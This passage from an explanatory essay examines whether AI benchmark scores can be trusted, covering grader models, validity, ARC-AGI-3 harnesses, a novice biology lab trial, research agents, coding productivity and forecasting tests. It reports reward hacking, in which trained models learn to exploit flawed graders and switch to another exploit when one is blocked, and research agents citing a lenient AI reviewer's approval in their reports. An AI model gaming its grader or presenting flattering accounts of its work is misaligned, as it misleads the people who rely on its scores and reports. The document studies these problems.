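The gold grader had supplied the training data for those graders, so it wasn't a fully independent check. GPT-4.1 hadn't supplied any, yet in a creative writing test it preferred one of these models, which had only 8 billion parameters, to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A separate grader that uses the same list of criteria also can't make up for what the list omits. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when a model was trained with the stronger grader, graders using the criteria preferred the trained model, while graders judging overall quality without them preferred the original. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less factually correct.

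Fresh trusted labels provide a more direct check. In the last row of the earlier table, an expert who examined 100 of the submitted answers would find about 80 wrong. *Better Call Reward* (2026) shows that such a check can reveal a problem early in training. As a legal reasoning model was trained, its accuracy on 84 labelled examples fell from 50% after 15 steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, even as the training reward rose. By the end of training, its accuracy on a separate set of 320 examples had fallen by 43 percentage points.

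The labels have to be new because people can overfit a grader to a trusted sample as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a grader's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a set of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If the full set included those 15 and every project counted equally, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

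Evaluators can also look for tests that are harder to pass with a wrong answer than with a right one. The earlier request for the factors of a large number is an example, but few tasks are like this, and the evidence for applying the idea to grader models is mostly indirect. The safest grader in Lyu and colleagues' experiments accepted each kind of worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and the model never learned to exploit it in six runs. It was also the smallest of the seven graders, with half a billion parameters.

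Yang and colleagues tried to make shortcuts less rewarding by randomly ignoring some criteria at each training step. With about half the criteria ignored, the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score late in training was 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on science questions. But its science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. Fixing one known flaw at a time seems less promising. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of worthless answer in each of four runs, the model learned to exploit another kind every time.

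## Whether scores predict results outside the test

A benchmark can have a perfect answer key and grader and still not measure the ability it is named after. Suppose a test of "medical skill" consists of 500 questions about drug doses, all with correct answers in the key. A model that scores 95% knows a lot about drug doses, but the score is little evidence of whether it would notice that a patient has described two illnesses at once. Correcting the answer key, as reviewers did for the physics benchmarks, wouldn't fix this.

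Whether scores predict results outside the test is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports what people take a score to mean. Psychologists faced this problem first, because nobody can look up a person's true intelligence and compare it with a test result. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl with formalising the concept of validity and argues that it applies directly to AI.

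### Content, construct and predictive validity

A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover the whole subject it is meant to test. The AIME is an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) points out that results on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A benchmark made from AIME problems may therefore be a poor test of mathematics in general, even if it tests competition mathematics well.

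Construct validity concerns whether the score reflects the ability itself or something else that produces the same answers. GSM8K, the set of school problems with the miscounted apples, is supposed to measure reasoning in several steps, but its grader checks only the final number. A model that has memorised the problems can score as well as one that works them out. (Bean and colleagues use "construct validity" more broadly, and treat the other kinds as parts of it.)

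A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict what happens later or elsewhere. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions written by experts, and people have read high scores as a sign that a model could help a beginner in a laboratory, which is a testable prediction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can give consistent scores while leaving out much of what it is meant to cover, so consistency isn't enough to establish predictive validity.

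A test can have predictive validity without measuring the ability it predicts. A spelling test might predict fairly well which models write good legal summaries, because better models tend to be better at both. But it wouldn't measure legal ability, and the prediction would fail once a developer trained a model specifically to spell.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence of validity, though the reviewers counted even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users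 want. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale that corrects for chance), so the percentages are approximate.

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that benchmarks have a more basic problem than careless design. Once researchers accept a benchmark as the measure of an ability, they build systems to do well on it and gradually come to define the ability by it. If "reasoning" comes to mean whatever raises scores on reasoning benchmarks, no such benchmark can show that a model fails to reason. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. Goodhart's law assumes a fixed target, but he argues that the definition of the ability changes.

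His remedy is to state the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, work out what mechanism a system would need to have it, and ask whether a system without that mechanism could pass. If it could, the benchmark fails. GSM8K would fail because a system that memorises can pass it.

This is a useful question for benchmark designers, because a large enough table of stored answers could pass any fixed set of questions. But it is too strict as a general requirement, since someone who wants a bug fixed may not care which mechanism fixes it. Kalaitzidis also says that his approach should be rejected if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions equally well. Settling that requires data, and he supports his case with an audit of one research proposal. Checking scores against events that nobody designed as a benchmark is also a way out of the trap.

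### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

An evaluator has to know what was scored before checking whether the score predicts results outside the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The game determines whether a player has won, so scoring doesn't depend on an answer key that might be wrong.

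ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for the model, which preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

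| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the same "high" setting, changing the harness raised the score by 45 points. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000.

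The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, which makes it the better choice for comparing them. The Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the set-up matters for Sol, and it credits the gain to the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

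Someone who runs Astra in software that discards its reasoning after every step is using a weaker system than the one that scored 99.9%. Even for the stronger system, ARC Prize warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### Beginners in a laboratory

By mid-2025, leading language models were outperforming experts on benchmarks about planning and troubleshooting biology experiments. This raised the worry that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern with people working in a laboratory.

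The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were divided at random into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had equipment and goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

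The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The forecasters' predictions were far too high for both groups, but the result is weaker evidence about how much the models added. They expected the models to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The observed ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio they expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

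Other measures favoured the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the low completion rates, they planned an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, but much less than their benchmark scores had led people to expect.

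Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong answers on the cloning task, and people in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. But part of the gap exists because the benchmarks and the trial compare different things, not because the benchmarks are flawed. The benchmarks compare a model's answers with an expert's, whereas the trial compares beginners who have a model with beginners who have the rest of the internet. A model could answer every question better than an expert and still be little help to someone who can watch a video of the procedure.

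### AI agents and unpublished research

AI agents have also beaten human experts at several tasks in AI research, such as making a small language model train faster. These tasks have a fixed numerical target, and a program can score the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents could also do research without such a target.

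One study took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

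The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. Their research judgement was much worse. They dropped promising ideas after small tests, and one argued from a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A benchmark with a fixed target can't reveal these weaknesses, because its designers have already decided what is worth measuring and what counts as success.

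Two papers is a tiny sample, and an author's grade is a judgment, unlike a count of living cells in a dish. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

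Still, scores of 1 and 2 aren't borderline, and the conference would have rejected both papers without review because they exceeded its page limit. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes on one of the questions. The team could not test Anthropic's Fable 5, and it is unclear whether stronger models would make such mistakes too.

The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers. One of these, another copy of the model, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, and the study doesn't show whether this one can tell good papers from bad ones. A more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

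### More code and fewer extra releases

Programming benchmarks suggest that AI can do a large share of a developer's work, and developers who use it write much more code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of that code becomes finished software. It uses records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

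Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software. The 30% therefore covers only the other two kinds of tool, for which commits increased by 140%, so the gap is still large.

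Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a program is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and later human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, is

output = (½ × c⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3),

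where c is the amount of code and h is the human effort on later stages. Both start at 1. If c rises to 2.8 and h stays the same, output rises by only 24%. With an unlimited amount of code it would rise by 26%.

The number of new apps grew across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which.

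This doesn't show the benchmarks were wrong. A SWE-bench task ends once a patch passes its tests, and writing a patch is an early stage of producing software. A score can measure that stage accurately and still be a poor guide to how many products the company will finish. Commits are an imperfect measure too, since a developer can split the same work into more of them.

The study also isn't a randomised trial. Developers may adopt a tool just as they become busier, although the researchers matched them on earlier activity and found no difference in trends before adoption. A 2025 randomised trial that they cite found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. Their study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so the 30% may not apply to such software.

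### Forecasting as a test

Answers to an ordinary benchmark can leak into a model's training data, and a model with a search engine may find them online. Forecasting tests avoid both problems because the answers don't exist yet when the model responds. The model gives the probability of a future event, and evaluators score the forecast once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't.

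The best AI systems have improved quickly on such tests. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February 2026, professional forecasters were still ahead, and Metaculus projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, AI had probably matched superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on the institute's own benchmark. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

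These results don't yet show that AI is better than the best people. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results on ForecastBench date from 2024, so the claim of parity depends on a statistical adjustment between forecasts from different years. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, but the objection is sound. In the Metaculus Cup, people and machines answered the same questions, but the people who entered weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes such tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. As on ARC-AGI-3, the top entries also combine models with added software, in this case to divide up the research and gather data.

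The choice of questions can make a forecasting score misleading even when nobody could have leaked the answers. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and generates others from databases. On the market questions, forecasters are told the market's current price, which is itself a good forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given. After a correction for testing 527 forecasters, none had beaten the price by more than luck could explain. A program with no forecasting ability would therefore have outscored those 442 by copying the price.

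Questions that resolve soon are also overrepresented, because evaluators can't yet score those that resolve later. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes this criticism of ForecastBench, and the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Good results over four months may not carry over to forecasts ten years ahead.

Some of the most useful questions have no observable answer. A government might want to know how a policy would change the crime rate, but it can observe the crime rate only with the policy or without it, not both. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an attempt to get around this using the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This may show whether AI systems can tell causes from correlations, though a game is much simpler than a country.

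Even an ordinary forecasting question needs rules for deciding its answer. One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict data-centre development, and someone has to decide whether a temporary local ban counts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecaster that was asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Its response included the caveat that the country doesn't routinely measure how many people catch colds, so a real fall might be hard to prove. A forecasting test still needs an answer key, which someone writes after the event instead of before the test.

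### The limits of outcome checks

Models change faster than researchers can finish outcome checks. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the laboratory trial ended, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months later. Their trial is good evidence about beginners using the models of mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about those using late-2026 models.

They also take a lot of people's time. The trial scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for each of 153 people, or almost 24,000 hours in total. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed an expert who had already spent months on the question.

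Forecasting is cheaper, but its results are noisy. Suppose the true probability of each event is 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, but on any one question it is either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. An evaluator would need about 340 independent questions for the average gap to be twice its standard error. Real questions are often related, since one war or recession can affect many of them at once, so the evaluator would need more.

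Outcomes depend on the user as well as the model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work, which suggests that they could have got more help. But those who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Adding a group of trained biologists with the same models would have helped to show whether the beginners or the models were the obstacle. If the question is what beginners can do with AI, though, their mistakes are part of the answer.

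Somebody must also measure the outcome and decide what counts as success. After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because the original didn't suit the participants' materials. They didn't yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have been favouring either one, but another threshold could have given a different number of successes. A cell counter can also be wrong, though its errors are unlikely to match those of a benchmark's author.

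A single trial also can't establish a benchmark's predictive validity, because researchers would need results for several models to show that higher-scoring models lead to better outcomes. Participants in the laboratory trial could switch between models whenever they liked, so the trial produced one combined result for all the models. Testing five models separately, with groups of the same size, would take about five times as many participants with access to a model.

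Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by recording intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did. Far more people complete a step than the whole procedure, so differences between groups are easier to detect. But progress on early steps may not lead to the final result. In the GitHub data, someone who counted only commits would have concluded that AI had more than doubled developers' output.
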